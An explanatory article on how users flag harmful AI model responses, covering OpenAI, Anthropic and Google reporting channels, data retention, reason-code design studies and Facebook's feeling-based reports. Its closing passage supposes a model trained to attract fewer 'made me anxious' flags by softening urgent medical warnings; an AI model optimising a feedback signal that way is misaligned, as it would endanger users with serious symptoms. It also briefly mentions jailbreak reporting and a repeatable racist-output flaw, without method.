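# User feedback flags as a safety signal for AI assistants

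## What is a user flag, and what does it send to the developer?

A user flag is a deliberate report to the developer that a particular response from an AI assistant was a problem. Users can flag a response through a control in the product, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have, or through a reporting form. Developers test their models before release, but testers cannot try every question that millions of people will ask. Flags are one way for developers to learn about problems that appear after release.

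Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which household cleaners work well together, and it recommends bleach and an ammonia-based product, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. According to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the steps for reporting the mistake are the same on its website and in its phone apps. The user taps the thumbs-down under the message, taps "Select an issue", chooses "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts to submit. The chosen issue is a reason code, a preset category for what was wrong with the response.

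A flag can send the developer much more than the bad answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train its models on the entire conversation associated with a piece of feedback. That includes personal details from earlier messages, such as a child's asthma.

At OpenAI, automated systems and a trained team review reports of problematic content, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A group called Model Quality may also review user reports, and OpenAI says this group can apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on an unreliable source. That would help if the bleach advice came from a bad web page.

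The user may never learn the outcome of a flag. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated on 4 May 2026, to tell people "as appropriate" about enforcement that follows from their reports. The actions it lists include closing accounts, hiding custom versions of ChatGPT and removing forum posts. None of them fits the bleach case, in which no person broke a rule and the fault lay in the model's answer. Such a flag calls for a repair to the model or its sources, and OpenAI makes no comparable promise to tell the user about one.

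### How a flag differs from other signals

If the user taps the thumbs-down without adding anything, OpenAI receives a rating with no reason attached. A thumbs-down on the bleach answer looks the same as one on a clumsy birthday poem until somebody reads the conversation. In *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google asks people who found a response unsafe to select "Offensive / Unsafe" because the choice helps it understand the rating.

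Many users rate a response without explaining why. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. About 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and 29% had written text to go with their feedback. The survey targeted people who had already given feedback, so neither figure describes ChatGPT users in general. The gap still suggests that a developer will receive far more ratings than explanations.

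An alert from an automated classifier starts without the user. A classifier is software that scans conversations for signs of harm, and in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) the company explains that its own classifiers are versions of its Claude model, each set to detect a specific type of policy violation while the conversation goes on. Such software can pick up harm that the user did not notice, or that the user was asking for. Its limit is that somebody must first have decided what it should detect. Much of this detection also concerns misuse by users: OpenAI says that when its tools find problematic content it typically warns the user or blocks the response, and in rare cases bans the account. A classifier tuned to catch misuse could easily pass over an innocent question with a dangerous answer, and there a flag is worth most. (Companies also write "flagged"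 of chats that their software has picked out. In those cases no user need have complained about anything.)

A support complaint also comes from a user, but it concerns the service in general, such as a payment, a lost chat or a broken feature. OpenAI separates these complaints from content reports. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs European users with general queries to a support chat and provides a separate form for reporting illegal content. A support complaint can describe harm in detail, such as a parent's account of weeks of worrying conversations. But it may not identify a specific response, and it reaches safety staff only if support staff recognise that it describes harm.

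A formal incident report usually comes from an organisation, either the developer or a business that uses the assistant. It describes something that has already happened and goes to a regulator or another body, in some cases because a law requires it. It can establish who was harmed and what the organisation did next. A flag shows only that one person judged one response to be bad, often before any harm had followed, and that person may have been wrong. In the bleach case, the user who catches the error can send a flag, whereas an incident report would more likely follow if somebody breathed the gas and went to hospital.

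### The reporting channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

As of late 2026, OpenAI's controls depend on what the user is reporting. Ordinary chats use the thumbs-down button. Shared conversations, custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) and advertisements each have their own report option in a menu or on the page. Websites published with ChatGPT Sites have no report option in the product, and OpenAI sends people to a web form instead.

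The web form matters because someone outside the chat, such as a person whom a response defames, cannot use the thumbs-down. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, a person has to prompt ChatGPT before the interface will accept their feedback. On the form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for links to the content where they exist, any helpful detail, and the specific law if the reporter thinks the content is illegal. The company treats the report as confidential and says that an acknowledgement should follow. For shared conversations, an older OpenAI article, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, adds that the reporter does not need to sign in.

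In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to report 20 harmful responses about self-harm and eating disorders through the form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, its researchers had received one reply after two weeks, and it did not identify the report it was answering. The test covered only one account and the web form, so it gives no evidence about flags that users send with the thumbs-down.

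Anthropic's published reporting instructions conflict. An older help page, Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, which refers to 2024 as an election year, told users to press the thumbs-down under a response to report it to the Trust and Safety team. The instructions on the current help page, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, do not mention the thumbs-down. They direct people with safety issues to an email address and ask for enough detail to reproduce the problem. They also list a form for content that breaks Anthropic's policies or local law, a report button on shared chats, and another form for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods of repeatedly getting past the model's safeguards.

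It is still an official channel. In its current *Usage Policy*, Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or through the "report issues" thumbs-down button. But a Claude user who first looks up how to report a safety issue will find the slower route, email. Writing an email that lets a stranger reproduce the problem takes much more effort than two taps, and some people will presumably give up.

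Google places "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons under each Gemini answer, and users can add a reason and a comment. The menu beside the buttons has a separate "Report legal issue" option, and the help panel has a general "Report a problem" form. Users must sign in to give feedback on a response. Those on school accounts, or on work accounts with a Gemini Advanced subscription, cannot add further feedback or attach content, so they can send Google little beyond the rating.

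Reporting to Anthropic or OpenAI also carries a small risk. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, and OpenAI says misuse of its complaints process may lead to action.

### What travels with a flag, and how long it stays

All three companies collect the surrounding conversation along with the response. Without that context, a reviewer reading the sentence about bleach and ammonia could not tell whether the user had asked for cleaning advice, a chemistry lesson or a list of things never to do. The companies differ in what else they collect and how long they keep the data.

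| | What the developer may collect or use | Link to the account | How long it is kept | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire associated conversation | Steps to reduce personal information in training data | General rule for chats: deletion within 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions | Possible, even after the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | The entire related conversation, with custom styles and preferences, but no raw content from connected services | Removed before Anthropic uses the feedback | Up to 5 years | Possible |
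| Google | The associated conversation, with uploads and content from connected apps | Removed from reviewed feedback that Google retains | Up to 3 years | Possible |

Personal ChatGPT accounts have a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default. Turning it off keeps new conversations out of training, unless the user gives feedback. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, one thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the whole conversation available for training again. OpenAI uses conversations with its support desk for training only if the setting is on. A user who has opted out therefore shares less data for training by complaining to support than by flagging the response, although the flag is the more precise report.

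OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account and removed identifying details, or must keep it for security or legal reasons, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps anything a user submits with the thumbs buttons or as a bug report for five years. It formerly kept such data for ten. Anthropic removes an ordinary chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems mark a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic can therefore keep the text of a chat longer after a user complaint than after a classifier alert.

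Sending feedback extends retention most sharply for Google users who have chosen the most privacy. When a Gemini user has turned off the "Keep activity" setting, Google keeps chats with the account for 72 hours. If the user then sends feedback, Google collects the previous 24 hours of chats as context and may retain the reviewed material for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (question-and-answer section dated 26 October 2026). A user who flags the bleach answer in the evening could also send Google that morning's questions about a divorce. Specially trained teams read the feedback, and Google notes that the law sometimes requires this human review.

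Removing the link to the account protects the user but limits what a reviewer can learn from the flag. Anthropic does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations. A reviewer working from the feedback can judge the flagged conversation, but cannot check whether the same person received similar advice the week before or write back to ask what happened next. Harm that builds up over many separate chats would be hard to see.

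Developers also differ in what they collect from connected services when a user flags a response. Assistants increasingly read users' email and files, and something in those documents may cause a harmful response. Google collects the personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Anthropic leaves out the raw content unless someone has copied it into the conversation. Anthropic's policy better protects the privacy of users and of the people whose messages they keep, but its reviewers may see a strange answer without the text that produced it.

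Business accounts follow different rules. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. In its Playground, a page where developers try out models, OpenAI shows the thumbs-down only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing. A person who presses it can then choose to send the conversation up to that point, including files. When a commercial user sends feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, much as it does for consumers, and includes the model settings.

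### ChatGPT's first feedback form

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it encouraged users to report problematic outputs through the interface, particularly harmful outputs in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning those that ordinary people would encounter without trying to trick the model (OpenAI, 2022). It also asked users to report harmless content that its filter flagged and harmful content that it missed, as a check on the automated system. From 30 November to 31 December 2022, people could also enter harmful or untruthful outputs in a contest, and winners received up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's developer service (*ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules*).

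A thumbs-down opened a box for free text, with checkboxes that Cooper and Zafiroglu trace to a common principle in AI research that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. One checkbox read "This is harmful / unsafe". The label appears in an early thread on OpenAI's community forum, *How do report a flaw in the ChatGPTs moderation model to OpenAI*. A user there had found a repeatable way to make ChatGPT produce racist text but had not recognised the thumbs-down as a way to report it. The user complained that ChatGPT had no flag button, and another user replied that the thumbs-down led to one.

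By May 2024 OpenAI had replaced the open text box with preset categories. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a narrowing from free-form reports to text boxes to single buttons that supply training data. OpenAI had asked for reports of harm, but most of the 152 early users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written feedback did so to improve performance or report a fault. Social or ethical concern about ChatGPT's outputs was the least common main motive apart from a miscellaneous "other" group. Today's "Safety or Legal concern" category takes one more tap to reach than the old checkbox did, and it covers both dangerous advice and legal grievances.

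### Reporting rate and precision

The reporting rate is one of two numbers that describe how good a set of flags is as evidence of harm. It is the share of harmful responses that users flag as harmful. If an assistant gives 1,000 harmful responses and users flag 20 of them as harmful, the reporting rate is 2%. A thumbs-down alone does not count, because the user has not said that the problem was harm.

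Precision is the share of safety flags that reviewers confirm are about a harmful response. Suppose users sent 50 safety flags that week. Reviewers find that 20 are about harmful responses, while the other 30 come from people who disliked a refusal, disagreed with a political answer or tapped the wrong item. Precision is then 20 out of 50, or 40%.

The two numbers are unequally hard to find. A developer can work out precision from its own files, by having people review the flags or a random sample of them, although the answer will depend on what the reviewers count as harmful. For the reporting rate it also has to know how many harmful responses nobody flagged, and the flags contain no trace of those. The relation between the quantities is simple:

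harmful responses = safety flags × precision ÷ reporting rate

With the figures above, 50 × 0.4 ÷ 0.02 gives 1,000. But a developer that has only the flags knows the first two terms and must guess the third, the reporting rate. If that rate were 20%, the same 50 flags would imply 100 harmful responses, and if it were 0.2%, 10,000. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the number of flags doubled next month with precision unchanged, the assistant might have become more dangerous, or the developer might have moved the button somewhere more noticeable.

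## How should a flag control and its list of reasons be designed?

A developer can change how many flags it receives without changing the model, for example by moving the button, renaming a reason code or adding a step to the form. Poor design can prevent a person who sees a harmful response from finding the control, recognising it as the right place to report harm, or picking a reason that sends the flag to someone who can act on it.

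Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that regulators and industry bodies call for user feedback on AI products but offer little advice on how to collect it. Their study, a collaboration between the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the shopping site eBay, tested several of the design choices.

### The eBay study

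The researchers first inspected 40 products with generative AI features, from ChatGPT and Claude to shopping tools such as Amazon's Rufus. Eight had no feedback mechanism as of March 2025. For the other 32, six of which were eBay's own, they recorded where the control was, which reasons users could choose, and whether harm and bias appeared at the top level of the list.

Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, product managers, engineers and lawyers, assessed 12 of these products. Each watched recordings of three randomly assigned products and rated them on 11 criteria, such as how easy the control was to find and whether users could report offensive or harmful content.

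The researchers then built a clickable prototype of a feedback form and tested it with 13 eBay users in the United States, in video interviews of about an hour. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined running into a problem, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response. They then showed how they would report it to eBay, thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers showed them other designs and wordings and asked which were clearer.

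This is too little evidence to support much general advice. The researchers spread 13 people over ten problem scenarios, so most scenarios had only one or two people, plus a few more when an interview left time for a second problem. Participants were 36 to 70 years old, and five used eBay's AI features less than once a year. All the features concerned shopping, and nobody had been harmed. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although researchers from outside eBay planned, ran and analysed the user tests.

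A test of this kind works well for finding ways people misread a form, because one confused person is enough to reveal a problem. It cannot show how common the confusion is, and Frik and colleagues did not measure whether a better form leads people to submit more flags.

### Thumbs or a separate report path

Participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose the thumbs-down. Some who imagined a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful response, skipped it. They saw the thumbs as a way to vote and searched the menus for a report option or a link to customer support. Some expected to complain to the chatbot itself, but the complaint would stay in the conversation unless the developer had connected the chat to its reporting system.

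This result is awkward for safety because people hesitated over the control in the cases where a flag would be most useful. The researchers tried putting a flag icon beside the thumbs, but some participants could not tell how it differed from the thumbs-down. The other alternatives did no better. A text link was easier to overlook and did not allow a quick vote, and one participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

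Frik and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the thumbs as the main control for every kind of problem and adding a separate "Report a problem" option, which can carry a flag icon, in a menu. This option is for people who want to report bugs, potentially harmful content or legal concerns and do not think a thumbs-down is serious enough. Some participants had already looked in the menu, and the text beside the flag there may avoid the confusion that the bare icon caused. The thumbs-down form also keeps the harm codes, so users can report harm by either route.

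The separate option needs a clear name. Staff who reviewed existing products found "Report" too vague on its own, and some menus offered both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation". A Gemini user who received a dangerous medical answer could reasonably think that neither of Google's options, "Report a problem" and "Report legal issue", applied.

A separate path also tends to grow longer than the thumbs-down form. On the form described in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, the company asks people to explain why the content breaks the law or Mistral's terms, choose a country and confirm the report. It also requires a name and email address, except for reports of child sexual abuse material. The company needs the address to ask for more information and the country to determine which law applies. But a user who only wants to report that the assistant gave a wrong dose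 has to do much of the same work as someone making a legal complaint.

Evidence from social media also suggests that a menu option should not be the only way to submit a flag. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Available but Not Usable*, set 11 teenagers six privacy and safety tasks, including reporting content, on apps such as TikTok and Instagram. Most attempts took more effort than the shortest route the researchers had mapped, partly because the teenagers had to work out where to start. Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam (2025), in *Prototyping Compliance*, asked nine designers to review a reporting process modelled on Facebook's. Several described the report option as "hidden" or "buried", and some objected that a worried parent and a professional reporter of illegal content had to follow the same steps. These findings support giving an AI assistant a short form within the chat and a longer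 one for people making a legal claim.

Every participant in the eBay tests noticed the thumbs below a response, but some missed them over an image. A bold label such as "Share feedback" made them easier to notice and made it clear that the button led to more than a vote. Controls that appear only when the user hovers over a response or holds a finger on it are harder to find. The researchers also found products that let users give feedback on the web but not on a phone, and they advise offering the same form on both.

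Users can see a control and still not know what it applies to. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest response or to the whole feature. If an assistant returns text, a picture and several links together, a reviewer may not know which the user meant. Separate thumbs for each part would help, although the eBay staff worried that users would then wonder which pair to press. Letting the user choose the part on the form avoids the extra buttons but adds another question.

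### What to call harm

Every list of reasons in the inspected products covered quality faults, such as irrelevance, inaccuracy or poor tone. Only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and a few of those placed these codes below the top level. Frik and colleagues point out that without a harm code, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about harm. A user who flags a harmful response anyway will probably choose "Inaccurate". The developer then has no record that the user considered the response harmful, and the rate at which users report harm looks lower than it would if the list had a harm code.

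Adding a reason to the list helps only if people understand it as the developer intends. Participants took "Unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger, whereas the researchers also meant online threats such as harassment and bullying. People who chose "Harmful or unsafe" or "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", so neither worked as a separate category. Some participants also could not see how bias would apply to shopping features.

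The researchers propose merging these three codes into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This shortens the list and means users don't have to make a distinction that the participants did not draw. But the researchers acknowledge that a company that must show how it handles bias may want to count complaints about bias separately.

The merged wording seems reasonable for a shopping site, but designers of a general assistant should hesitate to copy it. Physical danger is a marginal problem for a tool that writes product descriptions but a central one for an assistant that answers questions about medicines. For that assistant, the participants' reading of "unsafe" would be an advantage, but the merged label drops the word. "Inappropriate or harmful" would put a crude joke and a potentially fatal dose under the same code. A user might also skip the label before reaching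 "harmful", because a polite, well-written answer that gives the wrong dose does not look "inappropriate" in the everyday sense.

The overlap between the codes may also come partly from the scenarios. A person asked to imagine an offensive response will naturally choose "Offensive or inappropriate", whatever else they choose. Before merging the codes, a developer of a general assistant could test them on responses that are dangerous but civil, and could also try a separate label such as "Dangerous advice". The researchers' own guidelines recommend replacing "bias" with plainer words such as "unfair" or "one-sided", yet one of the merged labels still contains "biased", which is another reason to test.

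Participants also struggled to imagine when "Legal or copyright issue" or "Privacy issue" would apply, and they doubted that they could judge whether anyone had broken the law. The researchers suggest "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", where "potential" shows users that they don't need legal expertise. The word "concern" in OpenAI's "Safety or Legal concern" similarly lowers the threshold for reporting, but someone reporting bad medical advice has to recognise that their problem fits a label that is half about law.

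The quality codes also use developers' vocabulary. The inspection found "overactive refusal", "text rendering", "UI bug" and "Being lazy", with no explanation of what a lazy response would be. Plain wording can be brief. Nearly all participants preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem", because the longer version took more work to read and was harder to tell apart from the labels next to it.

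### How many reasons, and in what arrangement

Participants found the prototype's eight reasons manageable, and Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight, with "Other" at the end. A shorter list puts different harms under the same reason, while a longer one lets reviewers distinguish harms more finely but gives users more to read and more chances to choose wrongly. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for interface designers, warns that too many follow-up questions can lead people to abandon the form.

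The largest experiment on reason lists gives less reason to worry about their length. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) randomly assigned 2,936 American adults to one of 54 versions of a reporting form and asked each to report one of seven offensive, dangerous or fraudulent posts. Some people saw no list of reasons, some chose from nine categories, and others chose a category and then a subcategory. Participants rated how fully they felt they could express their objection on a seven-point scale, and the ratings averaged 5.23 with no list, 5.37 with one level and 5.30 with two. The second level did not significantly increase the effort that people reported.

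The differences are small, but the experiment could not measure everything that matters for a safety flag. Participants had agreed to complete a survey and had instructions to report a post, while a real user can close the form at the second menu. Shim and Jhaver also measured how people felt about the process, so the result is little evidence of whether they picked the right category.

**One choice or several.** A single response can be both false and dangerous. In 2014 the advocacy group WAM! collected reports of harassment on Twitter through a form with eight categories. According to *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), many people used the box beside "Other" to explain that several categories applied. In the experiment by Shim and Jhaver, 90 people suggested allowing more than one reason, although the researchers had deliberately included posts that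 fitted several reasons.

Frik and colleagues recommend letting users select several codes and telling them to "Choose all that apply". The instruction is necessary because, with the prototype's rounded buttons, most participants were unsure whether they could pick more than one or assumed they could not. Checkboxes made this clearer to some, but others preferred the buttons because they were easier to hit. If users can select several codes, the developer needs a rule for where to send a flag that carries both a quality code and a harm code, and must avoid counting that flag twice.

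A nested list of reasons shows a few broad categories and opens the details after a tap. This saves space on a phone, but users cannot see every reason at once. If the developer puts harm inside a broad category such as "Problem with content", a user may never find it. It is less risky to make "Harmful" visible from the start and nest only its details. Users who choose it can then say whether the problem was medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, and those who skip that second step have still reported harm.

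Frik and colleagues suggest moving popular codes to the top of the list and perhaps rewording or removing those that people seldom use, but they would keep harm codes however rarely people choose them. Ordering by frequency alone would probably put a harm code below the codes for accuracy and tone. Their guidelines also allow ordering by severity, which would keep it near the top.

Most of the participants the researchers asked found a list of reasons tailored to the particular feature more relevant than a shared one. But a shared list lets the developer compare features. OpenAI's dialog for reporting a shared ChatGPT conversation includes "harmful or offensive" and "sexual abuse" among its reasons, according to a help page, whereas its thumbs-down form has "Safety or Legal concern". The same response could therefore get a different code depending on where somebody flagged it, and the combined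 totals will not be meaningful unless staff translate one list into the other.

In Shim and Jhaver's experiment, adding a text box had a much clearer effect than changing the list of reasons. People's sense that they could express their objection rose from 4.94 to 5.67. The effort they reported rose slightly, from 3.66 to 3.86, and they were no less willing to use the form again. A list of reasons also helped people feel heard when there was no text box, but it made no significant difference when there was one.

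The developer still needs the list, because somebody has to read and sort free text. Several of the eBay participants thought a company was most likely to use feedback that had both a code for sorting and a comment for detail. A comment can also record what no code covers, such as whether the user followed the advice before discovering the mistake, which could distinguish a near miss from an injury.

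The label on the text box affects whether people use it. When the label was "Do you have any other feedback?", some participants thought the box was only for problems missing from the list, so the researchers prefer "Do you have any additional comments?". They also advise against offering "Other" without a text box, because eBay staff thought this could suggest that the company wanted only predictable answers.

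The researchers think both the codes and the comment should be optional, because people who believe they must write something may leave without sending even the thumbs-down. One participant disagreed and thought the word "optional" let users "off the hook". The participant has a point about safety flags, because a thumbs-down alone does not show that the problem was harm. Requiring a reason would produce more codes per submission, but it would probably lose some submissions and lead hurried users to pick the first code. Asking "Can you tell us more?" seems the better compromise. The form should also wait for the user to press "Submit". Some of the inspected products sent the feedback as soon as the user tapped a reason, before they could add another or correct a mistake.

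### Codes users understand and codes reviewers can route

A person who has just received a disturbing response knows what happened to them, but a reviewer needs to know which policy or law may apply, how urgent the case is and who should handle it. The words that come naturally to users are often too broad for the reviewer, and most users don't know enough to use the reviewer's terms. Even the designers in the workshop run by Sekwenz and colleagues were unsure how to choose between categories such as "hate crime" and "intellectual property violation". One said the system seemed to be "talking to a lawyer, not a person who's just been harmed".

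In 2021 Twitter began testing a form that separated the two tasks. It first asked people what had happened, in everyday language. Twitter then suggested the rule the post might have broken and asked whether this was right. Staff compared the method to a doctor asking where it hurts before making a diagnosis. When the form became available to everyone in 2022, Engadget reported Twitter's statement that "actionable reports" had increased by 50% after six months of testing.

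That figure is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the wording, because the redesign also made it easier to report abuse of somebody else and added options for hate speech. Actionable reports could also have risen because more people reported, even if the share that were useful did not improve. Twitter's staff acknowledged that most reports concerned posts that were upsetting but did not meet the definition of a violation. A form in users' own words is likely to attract many such reports. Some will be noise, but others may reveal a harm the company has not yet written a rule for.

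AI developers have an advantage in making this translation because the conversation usually arrives with the flag. A reviewer or a classifier can identify that the exchange concerned a prescription drug, so the user doesn't need to choose "Medical". The conversation may not show that the advice was wrong for this person, or that they acted on it. The list of reasons can therefore focus on what the user knows, and the developer can add the subject and policy category afterwards. Reasons that describe a feeling, such as "made me anxious", take this approach further.

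The translation can go wrong, and users will not notice the mistake if the translation is hidden from them. Twitter's confirmation step guards against this but makes the form longer. A developer can at least store the user's original code beside the category that its staff or software assigned. Reviewers can then check a sample for mistakes, and later changes to the policy categories will not erase what users reported.

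### One medical answer under three lists

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks an assistant what to take for a sore knee. The assistant recommends ibuprofen without warning that taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist catches the mistake, and the user returns to the chat and presses the thumbs-down. The table shows what happens to this flag under three different lists of reasons at an imaginary company with separate teams for answer quality, safety and legal complaints.

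| Reasons on the list | What the user probably picks | Where the flag lands |
|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate", "Not relevant", "Wrong tone", "Other" | "Inaccurate" | The quality team, among wrong film dates and faulty sums |
| "Inaccurate", "Not relevant", "Safety or Legal concern"; one choice | "Inaccurate" or "Safety or Legal concern" | The quality team, or a queue that mixes dangerous advice with copyright complaints |
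| "Inaccurate or misleading", "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful", "Other"; several choices and a text box | "Inaccurate or misleading", perhaps with "Inappropriate or harmful" and a comment | The quality team, or the safety team if the user also picks the harm code |

With the quality-only list, the company may well correct the answer about ibuprofen, but its safety figures won't include the flag. With the second list, the user can report danger but must choose between two true descriptions. A user who thinks first of the factual mistake will pick "Inaccurate", with the same result. If they think of the bleeding instead, their flag will go to the mixed queue, where staff must separate it from legal grievances before anyone with medical knowledge sees it.

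With the third list, the user does not have to choose between the two codes. If the user selects both, and the company routes the flag by the more serious one, the flag goes to the safety team with the reason attached. This still depends on the user seeing a polite answer as "Inappropriate or harmful". People tend to read "unsafe" as physical danger, so Gemini's "Offensive / Unsafe" might work better, unless "Offensive" puts them off first. A comment such as "my pharmacist says this could make me bleed" would help under any label, but only if somebody reads it or software searches for it.

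In all three cases, the flag can be recorded as a complaint about accuracy. A company that looks for dangerous advice only under its harm code will miss these flags, so it also needs to check "Inaccurate" flags on subjects such as medicine, where a factual mistake can injure someone.

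## Can a feeling such as “made me anxious” be a useful reason?

A reason code can name a fault in the response, such as "Inaccurate", or an effect on the user, such as "made me anxious". A reviewer can check an answer flagged as inaccurate and disagree with the user. The reviewer has no grounds to dispute that an answer made the user anxious, but still doesn't know whether it was bad, because good answers can also make people anxious.

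No major assistant appears to offer "made me anxious" or a similar feeling as a reason. The reasons that OpenAI and Google list in their help pages, such as "Safety or Legal concern" and "Offensive / Unsafe", describe the response. It is unclear whether any commercial mental health app or companion app (one that acts as a friend or partner) offers a feeling as a reason. Mental health chatbots do ask how people feel, but they use the answer to decide what to do next. Woebot, in the version tested by Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), asked about the user's mood and then offered a matching exercise.

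In Britain, people can already report distress outside the apps. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which anyone can use to report "harm or distress" caused by a regulated mental health tool, according to NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*. But some mental health apps count as wellbeing products, which the regulations do not cover. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, spoke to 200 adults, teenagers and professionals for the regulator, and few of the users had heard of the scheme.

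### Facebook's photo reports

The main precedent for feeling-based codes comes from Facebook. In 2011 its engineers looked through photos that users had reported for nudity, hate speech and similar offences, and found mostly ordinary pictures. About 97% of the reports were in the wrong category, according to Radiolab's *The Trust Engineers* (2015), which features Arturo Bejar, the engineering director who led the work. Usually the person complaining was in the photo and disliked it. The form had no category for that, so people picked a false one to get to the next screen. A caller to NPR's *Facebook's Bejar Takes On Compassion Challenge* (2012) felt she had to report a picture of herself at a political event as indecent to get any response.

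Bejar's team added the question "How does the photo make you feel?" with a list of feelings to choose from. Half of the people who saw it picked a listed feeling. Another 34% chose "Other" and most often typed "It's embarrassing", although "Embarrassing" was on the list. When the team put "It's" in front of the options, the share picking a listed feeling rose to 78%. *Can Science Make Facebook More Compassionate*, an article in Greater Good from the Berkeley research centre that worked on the project, gives the same figure for a version that began "I don't like this photo because:". The figure measures how well the list fitted people's complaints, not how many people completed the whole form.

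Facebook would not remove a photo for being embarrassing, so the form suggested asking the friend who had posted it. When the message box was empty, only 20% of people wrote and sent a message. About half sent one when Facebook supplied a blunt standard text. Psychologists at Berkeley then wrote a gentler text that named the friend and the feeling, and 75 to 80% sent it unedited. Half of the friends who received it deleted the photo, compared with a third under the old system. These were early results from English-language users in the United States. The feeling words may not explain all of the improvement, because the new form also stopped offering to block or unfriend the other person, which left the message as the obvious next step.

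For 13- and 14-year-olds, psychologists from Yale replaced the word "Report", which some teenagers thought would bring the police, with "This post is a problem". Teenagers could say that someone "said mean things to me or about me" instead of having to call it harassment. The reporting form also asked which emotion they felt and how intense it was, and suggested help to match. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the share of this age group who completed the form rose from 11% to 82% during the work.

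The early form dealt with bullying and harassment, while the later one had more steps and covered more problems, so nobody can tell how much of this striking increase came from asking about feelings. Still, the increase is evidence against the idea that every extra step loses reports. Bejar's explanation is that teenagers will take extra steps if the steps help them. According to Greater Good, 43% of those who used the new forms contacted a trusted adult, up from 19% with the old ones.

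Facebook used feelings to keep many complaints away from its reviewers, whereas an AI developer would want "made me anxious" to help reviewers find harm that the other codes miss. Well over 90% of the issues people reported to Facebook broke no rule, and Bejar testified that fewer reports needed review once teenagers could say that somebody was just being annoying. Facebook could also pass a complaint to a friend who might be sorry and delete the photo, but no such person wrote an assistant's answer. The Facebook work is good evidence that people will pick a feeling when the list uses their own words, but much weaker evidence that feelings help reviewers find hidden harm.

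### What distress catches and what it misses

There is still a good argument for asking about feelings, since few users will have read a company's policy but they know whether an answer upset them. Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, released a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg arguing that a person who experiences racism or harassment is "the source of truth" about it. Bejar also testified that the content looked benign to Facebook's staff in half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences. The staff may have lacked the context that made it hurtful, or the content may not have caused the distress.

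Something similar could happen with an assistant. Suppose a user with a headache keeps asking questions late at night, and the assistant lists rarer and rarer diseases. Every statement is true and none breaks a rule about medical advice. The user would struggle to find a fault code for the conversation, but "made me anxious" would fit. A participant in the research by Humphreys and colleagues described this effect in online self-diagnosis, saying that people arrive thinking they might have depression and leave worrying that they might be bipolar.

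Most participants in that research thought they would find it very hard to recognise harm from an app. Moods change for many reasons, and if an app did not help, people tended to conclude that it wasn't right for them. A flag sent seconds after the user reads an answer has a clearer cause than a bad month does, but the code would still be poor at catching harm that builds up slowly.

A more serious problem is that users often find harmless answers distressing and harmful ones soothing. The table gives an example of each combination.

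| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Distressing** | The assistant tells a user whose chest muscles ache after lifting weights that they have a fatal heart condition | The assistant tells a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance now |
| **Not distressing** | The assistant tells the user with crushing chest pain that it is indigestion and they should get some sleep | The assistant tells the weightlifter that the soreness should fade in a few days |

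The code can catch only the two responses in the top row, and it cannot tell them apart. The indigestion answer is the most dangerous of the four, but the code misses it because the user goes to bed relieved. It will also miss other harmful responses that please users.

A good assistant will probably give far more correct warnings than false alarms. Suppose that in one week it gives 1,000 correct warnings to seek urgent care and 20 false alarms, and that 5% of the users in each group pick "made me anxious". The developer receives 50 flags about correct warnings and one about a false alarm, so the flag's precision in detecting false alarms is about 2%. If the developer then trained the model to attract fewer of these flags, the easiest way to succeed would be to soften the warnings, and some users with chest pain would be told about indigestion instead of being urged to seek care.

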